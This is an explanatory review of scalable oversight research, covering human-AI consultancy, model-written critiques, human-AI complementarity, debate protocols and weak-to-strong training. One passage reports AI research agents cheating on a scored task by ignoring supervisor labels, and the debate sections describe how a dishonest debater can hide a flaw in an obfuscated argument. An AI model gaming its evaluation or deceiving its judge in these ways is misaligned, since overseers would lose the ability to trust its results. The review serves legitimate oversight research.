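In a preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions with the help of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. The researchers had chosen the questions so that GPT-3.5's direct answers were right on exactly three of the four. Participants scored 55% before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, less than the 75% they would have scored by always copying its direct answers.

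Half the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers. They scored 73% and the other half scored 69%, but the difference was not significant in the planned tests. The arguments helped on the questions the model got wrong, however, and people who read them moved less towards the model's answer. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

They also read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer even though the model's direct answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model simply changed its answer and argued for the right one. In 40, the participant drew out a contradiction, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Some people can therefore catch a model's mistakes by questioning it, but in this experiment participants did so too rarely to make up for the times they talked themselves out of a correct answer.

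### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

For their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and access to the web. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 two-option questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language with a grammar based on logic. Participants first gave a probability for each option. They then read GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was usually but not always right. After about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools, they gave a final probability. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions.

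Half the participants also received guidance, a list of six questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check that particular answer. They scored 73%, and the group without guidance scored 74%. The experiment had a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of about four questions per person, so a large benefit is unlikely, but it could have missed a small one. Both groups scored below the 75% they would have got by believing GPT-4 every time.

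The guidance may have failed because it was poor. Experts judged that only 39% of the questions GPT-4 had written about its 12 wrong answers would steer a non-expert towards the truth. Among the questions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was still only 55%. Better guidance might help, but a model that hasn't identified its own error will struggle to direct someone else to it.

Researching GPT-4's answers raised people's confidence in them even when the answers were wrong. One participant who found nothing that disputed a wrong answer wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

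Finding nothing against an answer is some evidence for it, so this participant may have been reasonable. Suppose a search finds a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Someone who starts at 75% confidence should rise to 79% after finding none and fall to 50% after finding one. But her average confidence in the wrong answers should fall, from 75% to about 71%. If people start with sensible confidence and weigh what they find correctly, research should on average lower their confidence in wrong answers. An average rise suggests participants counted weak support too heavily or missed contradictions they could have found. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes.

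The experiment included only 12 wrong answers, so a few unusually misleading questions could have had a large effect. The participants also lacked expertise in the specialised fields involved, and experts might search better. Recchia and colleagues say that their results apply to simple methods and provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general. They know of no published test in which human judges did better with any other method than with open consultancy by a leading model.

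### Critiques written by models

The helper can look for faults instead of answering questions. This approach relies on the fact that confirming a bug on line 40 of a program is usually easier than finding it. At OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested the approach in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* by asking people to find flaws in summaries of one aspect of a short text. One text was a story about a king that ends by naming him as "Minecraft Steve". The summary set the story in a medieval kingdom, but according to the critique, the setting was a video game.

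People found about 50% more flaws when they could see a model's critiques. They were also 50% more likely to find the planted flaws in summaries that other people had written to mislead them. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the researchers found no clear sign that the models' ability to explain flaws was catching up with their ability to detect them. A model may therefore detect that an answer is bad without being able to explain why.

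Two years later, OpenAI studied AI critiques of computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one, so the researchers knew what a reviewer should find. They then used RLHF to train a critic, CriticGPT, to write reviews that people rated highly. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. It also caught more bugs than the human reviewers, who had a median of five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review.

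CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers who started from its draft caught about as many real bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones. They often deleted its comments but seldom added their own. Bridgers and colleagues later described this as the team failing to outperform the model. That is fair for the number of bugs caught, but it overlooks the drop in false alarms, and false alarms can lead a rater to reject good code.

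Both experiments mostly measured whether people found more flaws, not whether they were right to accept or reject an answer. This limitation matters particularly in the tests on code, where every program had a known bug. A critic that always reports a flaw would do well on those tests, but it would also report flaws in sound work.

Later studies have looked at the decision itself. In *RubricBench* (2026), two experienced annotators chose the better answer in 100 pairs, using a rubric for each. They were right 92% of the time with rubrics written by people, but only 61% of the time, not far above guessing, with rubrics written by Google's Gemini. In one case, Gemini's rubric rewarded following the instruction literally, which led annotators to accept an answer that broke safety rules. Two annotators are too few for precise figures, but a rubric that omits the important criterion can evidently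 mislead careful people.

*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) raises the possibility that a shared critique makes judges agree for the wrong reason. Four reviewers originally gave a machine learning paper scores of 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people who rated it from a single AI-written critique gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The critique may have given them better information or anchored them all to one view. One reviewed paper is not enough to tell which, and its true merit is unknown. If the critique did anchor them, their scores contain less independent information than the original four, even though they agree more closely.

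### Giving people the questions the model is unsure about

If people and models make different mistakes, a developer can exploit this complementarity by using the model's answers on some questions and people's answers on others. Bridgers and colleagues, who had proposed combining human and AI judgements in their Alignment Forum post, tested the idea at Google DeepMind in 2025.

The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini was accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. The researchers took its most common verdict as its answer and the share of runs that gave that verdict as its confidence. The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of several people was right 80.6% of the time.

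On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower, the order reversed, and people were more accurate than the model (71.3% against 60.5%). Using people's verdicts for those sentences and the model's for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy overall. The gain was only 1.6 points because people's 10.8-point advantage applied to just 15% of the sentences.

The researchers then tried nine ways of helping people with the low-confidence sentences. Some participants saw only search results, or search results with selected quotations. Others also saw some combination of the fact-checker's reasoning, verdict and confidence. One group saw arguments for opposite verdicts, a short form of debate.

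Only the search results with quotations significantly improved overall accuracy. On sentences the fact-checker had judged correctly, this evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. On sentences it had judged incorrectly, the evidence did not reduce accuracy, which was 64.0% with it and 61.5% without. When people also saw the reasoning and verdicts, their accuracy rose to between 84% and 86% where the fact-checker was right, but they did significantly worse than unaided people where it was wrong. The opposing arguments didn't help people where the fact-checker was right or hurt them where it was wrong, perhaps because participants ignored so much text.

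The harm from seeing the model's verdict is over-reliance, which means accepting the model's answer when one's own judgement or the evidence should have led one to reject it. Researchers can't observe over-reliance directly, so Bridgers and colleagues measured whether help made people less accurate on the questions the model got wrong. Quotations from web pages may avoid the problem because they can be sound even when the model's conclusion is wrong, and because readers still have to reach their own verdict.

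Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when several people voted on each low-confidence sentence with the help of evidence. Practice may explain some of the improvement over 89.3%, because this round was open to people who had taken part before. In a later round, practised raters without any help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%. Evidence no longer made a significant difference to them, and seeing the verdict with its reasoning and confidence made them less accurate. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they reported results on, which tends to overstate the combined accuracy. The finding that showing a verdict can do harm is therefore better supported than the exact size of the gain.

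### Wider tests of combining people and models

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this method with more than 420 people and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The 1,886 questions covered fact-checking, expert knowledge, long documents and the detection of deception. Fact-checking suits the method because evidence is easy to search for and the model's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy.

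The best combination answered 69.3% of the 952 test questions correctly and the model alone answered 68.9%, a difference of about four questions. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the study was far too small to distinguish such a gain from chance.

The gain was small because people were right and the model was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence was a poor guide to which questions those were. On the deception tasks, its confidence was no higher on average for right answers than for wrong ones. Yet people and the model complemented each other most on these tasks. People noticed manipulation and everyday fraud, while the model detected technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine work.

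Xu and colleagues also tested AI help on questions where the model was unsure. Showing people the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model's top answer was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. The researchers call this over-reliance, but it isn't by the measure Bridgers and colleagues used, because people did no worse on the questions the model got wrong than they had without help. People failed to benefit from the model's second suggestion, which was sometimes right.

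In another form of help, the model split each question into smaller ones and gave people the ones it was unsure about. This worked for some tasks on documents and facts but did not help detect deception. When given a conversation about gardening in which an assistant might be acting suspiciously, the model produced questions about gardening but none about whether the assistant was behaving oddly.

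The largest study so far is *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, by Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026). It used 3,957 questions from eight datasets, including factual questions, unsafe plans by AI agents and transcripts in which a model may be lying. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people and took the most common answer of three people as the human answer. Without help, people were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time.

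Shi and colleagues define opportunity as the share of all questions on which people are right and the model is wrong, so that using the human answer would correct an error. Risk is the share on which people are wrong and the model is right, so that using the human answer would introduce an error. For unassisted people and Sonnet, the opportunity was 12.7% and the risk was 15.5%. People and Sonnet were both right on 49.8% of the questions and both wrong on the remaining 22%.

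An ideal selector would pick the right answer whenever either the person or the model had it, so it would score 65.3% + 12.7%, or 78.0%. In general, its advantage over the better of the two equals the opportunity or the risk, whichever is smaller. If people never made a mistake that the model avoided, for example, the risk would be zero, and a developer could use people's answers every time.

The 78.0% is a generous upper limit because the ideal selector also picks people's lucky guesses. If every question were yes-or-no, someone tossing a coin would be right on half of the model's errors. For a model that is wrong 34.7% of the time, that would create an opportunity of about 17%, although no real selector could use it. Many of the study's questions had more than two possible answers, so guessing would add less, but some of the 12.7% is probably luck. The researchers also chose datasets on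 which a test model scored below 70%, so the opportunity is likely to be smaller on tasks that models handle well.

A person still adds more independent judgment to a model than a second model does. Human and model errors had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. Under the formula for correlated judges that Kohli applied to language models, a person and a model count as about 1.4 independent votes, and the two models count as 1.25.

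Real selectors captured almost none of the possible gain. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and source of answers. On average, the selectors scored 0.3 points below the better single source, even when the researchers chose the best selection rule for each combination after seeing the test results. A selector has to recognise the model's errors without knowing the correct answers, and confidence was only a moderate guide. For a randomly chosen pair of Sonnet's answers, one right and one wrong, the right one had the higher stated confidence 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

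### How accuracy can rise while correction falls

Shi and colleagues also gave people two kinds of help, whose effects are largely hidden in the total accuracy figures. In one, Sonnet provided up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short rationale and none marked as preferred. In the other, Gemini divided the task into parts, filled in those it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

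With Sonnet's suggestions, people's total accuracy slipped from 62.5% to 61.7%. On the questions Sonnet had got wrong, it fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. With Gemini's help, total accuracy rose to 64.5%, which looks like a modest success. The published figures make it possible to separate the questions that Gemini got right from those it got wrong:

| People's accuracy | Gemini right (63% of questions) | Gemini wrong (37%) | All questions |
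|---|---|---|---|
| Without help | 78% | 36.2% | 62.5% |
| With Gemini's help | 89% | 21.8% | 64.5% |

People gained 11.5 points where Gemini was right and lost 14.4 where it was wrong. The total rose because there were more questions of the first kind. If a is the model's accuracy, then

change in total accuracy = a × (change where the model is right) + (1 − a) × (change where it is wrong)

The more accurate the model, the more easily a small gain in people's accuracy on the cases it gets right hides a large loss on the cases it gets wrong. If the model is right 95% of the time, a 2-point gain on its correct answers cancels a 38-point loss on its errors. In the extreme case, people copy the model every time and correct none of its errors, yet their accuracy equals the model's, which would have been an improvement for the participants in this study.

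Whether this matters depends on what the judgements are for. Someone who plans to use people's answers directly should prefer the ones given with Gemini's help, since two more in every hundred are right. A developer who already has the model's answers wants people to correct its mistakes. People were right where the model was wrong on 13.2% of all questions without help, but on only 8.0% with it. If a selector always chose the right answer when either the person or the model had it, it would have scored 76.6% without the help and about 71% with it. People's errors also coincide more often with the model's when they have its help, so if the judgements are used to train a reward model, adding more of them won't average those errors out.

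Total accuracy can also hide a change in the kind of errors people make. One dataset asks whether an AI agent's plan is safe. People recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9% with Gemini's help, while their accuracy on safe plans rose. With Sonnet, they missed about 19% of these unsafe plans instead of 10%, which could be a bad trade-off for a safety check even if total accuracy improved.

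People seem to have relied too much on the suggestions. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, only 11% of people who chose a suggestion picked the right one on the dataset about lying models, and 16% on one about which reply a user preferred. Choosing among the three suggestions at random would have given 33%. Since nothing on the screen showed which answer Sonnet preferred, people probably found its rationale for that answer the most convincing. Gemini's help left people little to do. On a dataset about cultural knowledge, it had already filled in 96% of the parts.

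These comparisons were not randomised. Shi and colleagues collected the assisted and unassisted answers in separate studies and have no record that people were randomly assigned between them, so the groups may have differed in skill or effort. All the unassisted answers on the unsafe plans, for instance, came from just 11 people. The models that helped people also couldn't search the web, while the versions of Sonnet and Gemini used for scoring could on two of the datasets. A case counted as "the model was wrong" therefore isn't always one where the person saw a wrong suggestion. Each kind of help also used a different model, so the study can't show whether the method or the model caused a difference between them.

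Small choices in handling the data also had large effects. At one point the researchers' software discarded a quarter of the unassisted answers to the cultural questions because people had typed them in an unexpected format. This error, which the researchers found and fixed, had produced most of the apparent benefit of Gemini's help on those questions. People still did around 15 points worse where the model was wrong, with both kinds of help. That is consistent with Bridgers and colleagues, who assigned participants more carefully and also found that visible verdicts did harm. The most useful next experiment would be a randomised repeat that includes evidence without verdicts, which Shi and colleagues didn't test.

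### Experts who can only rule answers out

People can't over-rely on a model's answer if they never see it. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes such a method for questions that no single expert can answer. For example, a cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure that it isn't heart disease. The method uses many such partial judgements to estimate how often a model is right.

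Each question has K possible answers, and each answer belongs to one specialist's field. For every question, the researchers pick a specialist at random and ask whether the answer in her field is correct. If she says yes, they know the correct answer, but if she says no, they know only that this answer is wrong.

Take the questions where the specialist said no. When the model is right, its answer can't be the one she ruled out. When it is wrong, its answer is one of the K − 1 wrong ones, and it matches the one she ruled out with probability 1/(K − 1). If A is the model's accuracy and q is the share of these questions on which the model avoided the excluded answer, then 1 − q = (1 − A)/(K − 1) on average, which gives

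A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

If the model chose the excluded answer on 30 of 300 such questions, each with four options, then q is 0.9 and the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. Treating q as the accuracy would overstate this estimate by 20 percentage points.

The formula assumes that the excluded answer is equally likely to be any of the wrong ones. Picking the specialist at random ensures this. If specialists could choose which questions to comment on, they might rule out mostly absurd answers, which the model would avoid too. In the worst case, q would be 1 and the model would appear perfect.

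The method also needs specialists who don't make mistakes. Suppose each specialist in the example wrongly rejects the correct answer 10% of the time when it falls in her field. About 3% of the exclusions would then be false. If the specialists' mistakes are unrelated to the model's, a model that is 70% accurate would appear to be about 64% accurate. The error is larger than 3 percentage points because the formula multiplies every mismatch by three.

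Partial judgements carry less information than full answers, so more of them are necessary. Yin and colleagues show that matching the precision of n fully answered questions takes

(1 + (K − 2)/A) × n

exclusions. For four options and 70% accuracy, that is about 3.9 times as many. With 300 exclusions the estimate of 70% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, compared with 5 for 300 full answers.

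Yin and colleagues also used the estimate as the score in an automated search for better AI agent designs, and the resulting agents performed better. The score shows which of two systems is right more often, but it identifies a wrong answer only when the system chooses an option that a specialist has excluded. Calculating the score also requires questions with a fixed list of options that divide neatly among fields, a form that a diagnosis can sometimes take but a research plan or a long program usually can't.

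## Experiments in which weaker models stand in for human supervisors

Testing supervision methods on people is slow. The main experiment by Recchia and colleagues took several weeks and included only 12 wrong answers. Many researchers therefore replace the person with a model weaker than the one it supervises. This is cheap, and researchers can change one sentence of the weak model's instructions and rerun the experiment. They can also choose how much weaker the supervisor is, from a model slightly smaller than the one it supervises to one trained with a millionth of the computing power.

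Researchers have used these stand-ins mainly to study debate, in which the weak model judges an argument between stronger ones, and weak-to-strong training, in which it labels the examples that a stronger model learns from.

### The original debate proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two models to argue before a human judge. Each model answers a question, then the two take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which said the most true and useful things. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's errors. The method relies on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie.

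In one example of a debate, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice, one of the debaters, says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only this one line of argument about the two places, and the debate stops when one side has no reply that would change her mind.

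Debate could also let a judge check a calculation that is far too long to do herself. Suppose Alice claims that there are 170 prime numbers up to 1,000, when there are really 168. Bob asks her how many are in each half of the range. The true counts are 95 and 73, so if Alice's two figures add up to 170, at least one of them is wrong, and Bob picks a half she got wrong. After about ten halvings, they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. For the primes up to a billion, they would need only about 30.

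Irving and colleagues describe debate's potential in terms of complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge who can do only short calculations can solve problems in the class P. If a model gives her solutions to check, she can solve problems in NP. A debate with many rounds lets her solve problems in PSPACE, which most researchers believe is much larger than NP and which includes perfect play in many board games. This is only an analogy for human debates, because it assumes that the debaters play perfectly and that the judge never gets the last step wrong.

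Their first experiment already used a model as the judge. A small neural network learned to recognise handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels and was right 59.4% of the time. Two debaters who could see the whole image then committed to one true and one false answer, and took turns revealing pixels until the judge had six. The judge chose the correct digit for 88.9% of the images, even though the liar could try all nine wrong digits and needed only one to succeed. When the liar didn't have to commit to a digit in advance, the judge was right for 74.4%. The debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't fake them, so the experiment tested selective evidence and not false statements.

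### Arguments that nobody can untangle

Bob could win the argument about primes because he could work out which half contained the mistake. A dishonest debater can prevent this by making an argument whose flaw nobody can find. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) that the problem arose without prompting in earlier debate experiments.

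They illustrate it with a very large number that is the product of two unknown primes. A standard test quickly shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice claims it is prime anyway. She divides the possible factors into, say, ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters know at least one of these ten claims is false, but Bob can't tell which. If he challenges one at random, he will probably choose a true claim and lose.

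An earlier protocol, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), avoided the problem by making debaters write out their whole argument in a form that people can check. For a large program, debaters would have to document how and why every piece works, so the method would lose the short debates that made it attractive.

The newer protocol gives Bob an easier job. Alice, now called the prover, breaks her answer into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further. They continue until they reach a claim that a person can judge. At each step, Alice gains an amount proportional to Bob's error if she named its direction correctly, and loses that amount if she didn't.

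Bob no longer has to find the factor. He can give each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true and still say that Alice's argument is almost certainly false. If she challenges one of the ten, that claim is probably true, and Bob's estimate is then only 10 percentage points too low. If she splits that range into ten, his error shrinks to about 1 point, so she earns almost nothing from an argument whose flaw she can't locate either.

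Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't exploit on average, using a limited multiple of her computation. Their bound on that multiple includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice has to keep the number of subclaims at each step small.

An honest Alice can also lose if Bob casts a little doubt on every subclaim. Her guarantee therefore covers only stable arguments, in which small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Suppose two-thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, and Alice claims that most studies do. Overturning her claim would take serious flaws in a quarter of the favourable studies, so a 5% doubt about each study allows at most a 20% doubt about the claim. A proof with 100 essential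 steps is much less stable, because a 1% doubt about each step could make it certain that one of them fails. Alice can still win if she has a stable argument for the same answer. If there is none, the protocol rejects her answer even if it is true, which is usually safer than accepting a false one.

The theorem's original definition of stability had an error, which the researchers have since corrected. Even the corrected version may be hard to use in training. In the drug example, the doubt can grow by a factor of 4. If it grows that much at every step and there are five levels of subclaims, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of only 1/4⁶, or about 0.0002. A training algorithm could easily miss such a small advantage, since she can gain or lose nearly 1 at the final step alone.

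### Early tests of debate

In the best-known early successes of debate, the debaters could quote from a story that the judge couldn't read. Debate did better than consultancy both in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Michael and colleagues, and in a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues. According to Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the advantage weakens when the judge can read the story, which suggests that debaters helped partly by finding the relevant passages. Kenton and colleagues (2024) had weak models judge strong ones on tasks such as mathematics, code and logic. When the judge could see all the information, debate brought small gains or none.

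### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues investigated why debate helps some judges and not others when no information is hidden from them. A strong model, acting as proposer, writes a solution. The same model, acting as critic, says whether it agrees, and the two sides then argue for two rounds. A weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The researchers compared this with open consultancy, in which the proposer argues unopposed.

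The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems, with hidden tests as the ground truth, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must work out the rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another. The judge was much weaker than the proposer in some pairings. For instance, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles by itself, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

If 74% of solutions are right, a judge that accepts every solution is 74% accurate but never catches a mistake. The researchers therefore used macro-F1, which averages a score for identifying correct solutions and a score for identifying incorrect ones. The judge that accepts everything gets 85 out of 100 on the first and 0 on the second, so its macro-F1 is about 43.

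| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain from full debate | Gain from one critique | Judge checked the solution, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | +18.5 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | +17.7 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | +14.0 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | −1.6 | 82% → 31% |
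| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | +2.3 | 67% → 53% |

The gains, in macro-F1 points, are for full debate over consultancy and for a single critique over showing the judge only the solution. None of the gains in the last two rows is statistically significant, and the study could probably have detected a full-debate gain of more than 3 to 5 points in those rows.

The gain for the largest Qwen model came partly from the judge's original instructions, which told it to distrust the proposer's defence. This made the judge reject too many correct solutions when there was no critic. With simpler instructions, consultancy improved and the gain from debate fell to 7.3 points. Gains from full debate therefore range from about 7 to 16 points across the three successful pairings. The false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points in these pairings, so fewer wrong solutions would earn a reward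 in training.

Elasky and colleagues explain the split by two conditions. The critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and in the two unsuccessful pairings they were about equally good at it. The strong model was better at checking solutions than at writing them in all five pairings, so that second condition isn't enough on its own.

The judge also has to check what the critic says. If the critic claims that a program fails on a certain input, the judge can work through the program with that input or just summarise what each side said. The last column of the table shows how often judges did their own checking when their verdict was correct. The gpt-oss judge mostly stopped doing its own checking when there was a critic.

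Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether each is necessary. A judge may lose little by trusting a critic exactly as good as itself, which would explain why the scores in those pairings stayed flat. The evidence for the first condition is stronger, because the researchers also replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model and left the debates unchanged. The critic had less to add once the judge was nearly as good, and the score for consultancy rose from 69.2 to 80.5 while the score for debate barely moved, from 83.3 to 83.7.

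Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the successful pairings, verdicts after this statement matched verdicts after the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. On the code tasks, the researchers tried adding a second consultant that defended its own solution, but the results still fell short of debate. Criticism apparently helped the judge more than extra argument did. A developer could therefore save money by asking for one independent critique and skipping the rebuttals.

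The judges in the successful pairings scored within 3 points of their critics, so a developer who trusted the critic could have used its verdicts directly. The judge matters more when the critic might be dishonest, but the experiment didn't test this. The researchers didn't train any model to win debates, and they let the critic argue whichever side it believed. Rebuttals might be more useful against a critic that invents faults.

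### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Debate is meant to improve the supervisor's judgement, whereas Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether a strong model could learn to do a task well from a supervisor that does it badly. This might work because the strong model may already be able to do the task after its general training, so the supervisor's labels only need to show it which task people want done.

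The researchers, at OpenAI, first trained a small model on correct labels to create the supervisor. The supervisor then labelled new examples, with some mistakes, and a larger model, the student, learned from those labels. They also trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to estimate the best it could do. Their measure is

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

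Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the copy trained on correct labels is right 90% of the time. A student that scores 75% has recovered half of the gap, since 15 / 30 = 0.5. One that scores 60% has recovered none of it, and one that scores 54% has a result of −20%.

The measure becomes unstable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small. If the supervisor scores 70.0%, the ceiling is 70.1% and the student scores 71.5%, the student has recovered 1,500% of the gap by scoring 1.5 points above the supervisor. Published results do include such figures, so the underlying accuracies matter too.

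Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute differed by up to a factor of ten million. On 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it. On chess puzzles, the stronger models recovered more than 40% when the supervisor was only a little weaker, but almost nothing with the weakest supervisors. Training in several small steps, with each model supervising a slightly larger one, improved results on the puzzles.

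The results were worst for reward models. Student models that learned people's preferences from a weaker model's labels usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. The researchers concluded that basic RLHF will probably work poorly for models far more capable than their supervisors.

### Why copied mistakes matter

How much of the performance gap a student recovers depends on which of its supervisor's labels it copies. If it copies all of them, it recovers none of the gap. Suppose the supervisor answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly and the student copies 95% of those correct answers. If the student also copies 60% of the supervisor's mistakes, it gets the other 40% of those questions right, and its accuracy is 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 40%, or 78.5%. If it copies 90% of the mistakes, its accuracy is 69.5%, slightly worse than the supervisor's.

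Burns and colleagues found that students with much weaker supervisors often improved at first but began to get worse before they had seen every training example once. They first learned the task and then the supervisor's mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have raised the recovered share by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires the correct answers.

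They also tried rewarding the student for being confident in its own predictions, including those that contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the typical recovered share on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, the method did slightly worse than ordinary training, which makes sense because confidence helps only if the student's predictions are usually better than the labels.

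Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes earlier theoretical results that offer an explanation, in which a student improves on its supervisor because it can't fit the supervisor's mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) shows that the supervisor's quality still limits the student's and warns against training for too long on weak labels.

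*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that a supervisor's accuracy can be a poor guide to its usefulness. In one example, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. The student does better when the supervisors' largest errors follow a pattern it can't represent, because it then fails to learn them. The proofs cover a simple type of student whose predictions are linear in the labels, so they don't directly describe a large language model.

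The same theory explains why more unlabelled examples may not help. Li and Cai construct two situations that look identical to a developer without correct answers, but the better supervisor in one is the worse one in the other. The developer needs some correct labels to tell them apart, though sometimes only a few. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reaches a related result in a different framework, where training on weak labels doesn't converge on the right answer however much data there is.

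### Do the gains carry over?

Most early experiments tested students on the same kind of data they had trained on. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found that when the data changed, ordinary weak-to-strong training often left the student worse than its supervisors. The researchers got better results by combining several supervisors and learning how much weight to give each one.

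Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, found a similar problem in reward models. They trained students on one public collection of preferences and tested them on others that covered the same broad quality, such as harmlessness. One student recovered 1,537.5% of the gap on the collection it was trained on, a figure that was so large because the gap was tiny. On another collection, it scored 0.39 percentage points below its supervisor.

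Le and colleagues suspect that training on weak labels replaces generally useful knowledge with quirks of the dataset. They added a penalty for changing the student's internal representations too much, which gave the best or joint-best result in 41 of 60 comparisons. However, one student trained with the penalty still scored 2.61 points below its supervisor on a new dataset.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) reported a much larger improvement, found by AI agents. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a set of chat preferences. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%. The supervisor and student were small open models with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters.

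The agents' best method also worked on other datasets, recovering 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on code. But the agents could submit unlimited attempts and have each one scored against the correct answers. A developer supervising a model on questions that nobody can answer would have no such score. Some agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it chose that answer and ignored the supervisor's labels. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries.

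In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that a trial on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, produced no significant gain. The method they tried estimates which labels are wrong by comparing them with the student's preferences. When they asked Sonnet's base model to choose between two answers, its preferences were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect that a better way of asking would help.

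### How a model supervisor differs from a person

A large model may find it easier to avoid copying a small model's mistakes than a human's. Language models train on vast amounts of human writing, so a capable model can probably predict what a person would say, including when the person would be wrong. Its training prepares it much less to predict a smaller model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues warn that a student with human supervisors might therefore copy more errors than the students in their experiments did, so their results may be too optimistic.

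"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also warns that GPT-4 had probably seen similar questions during its general training, since human writing contains good answers to many of the paper's tasks. Knowledge that goes beyond what people have written may be harder to draw out with weak labels. However, the paper reports some gains in image models that had never seen a category label before the weak supervisor provided one, which suggests that the method doesn't depend entirely on the model having seen the task.

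Another difference could make the results too pessimistic. In the study by Shi and colleagues, two models' errors correlated more closely with each other than with people's errors. A weak model may therefore mislabel questions that the student would also get wrong, some of which a person would have labeled correctly. Nobody knows which of these differences matters most, so a student that recovers 80% of the gap under a weak model could recover more or less under a person.

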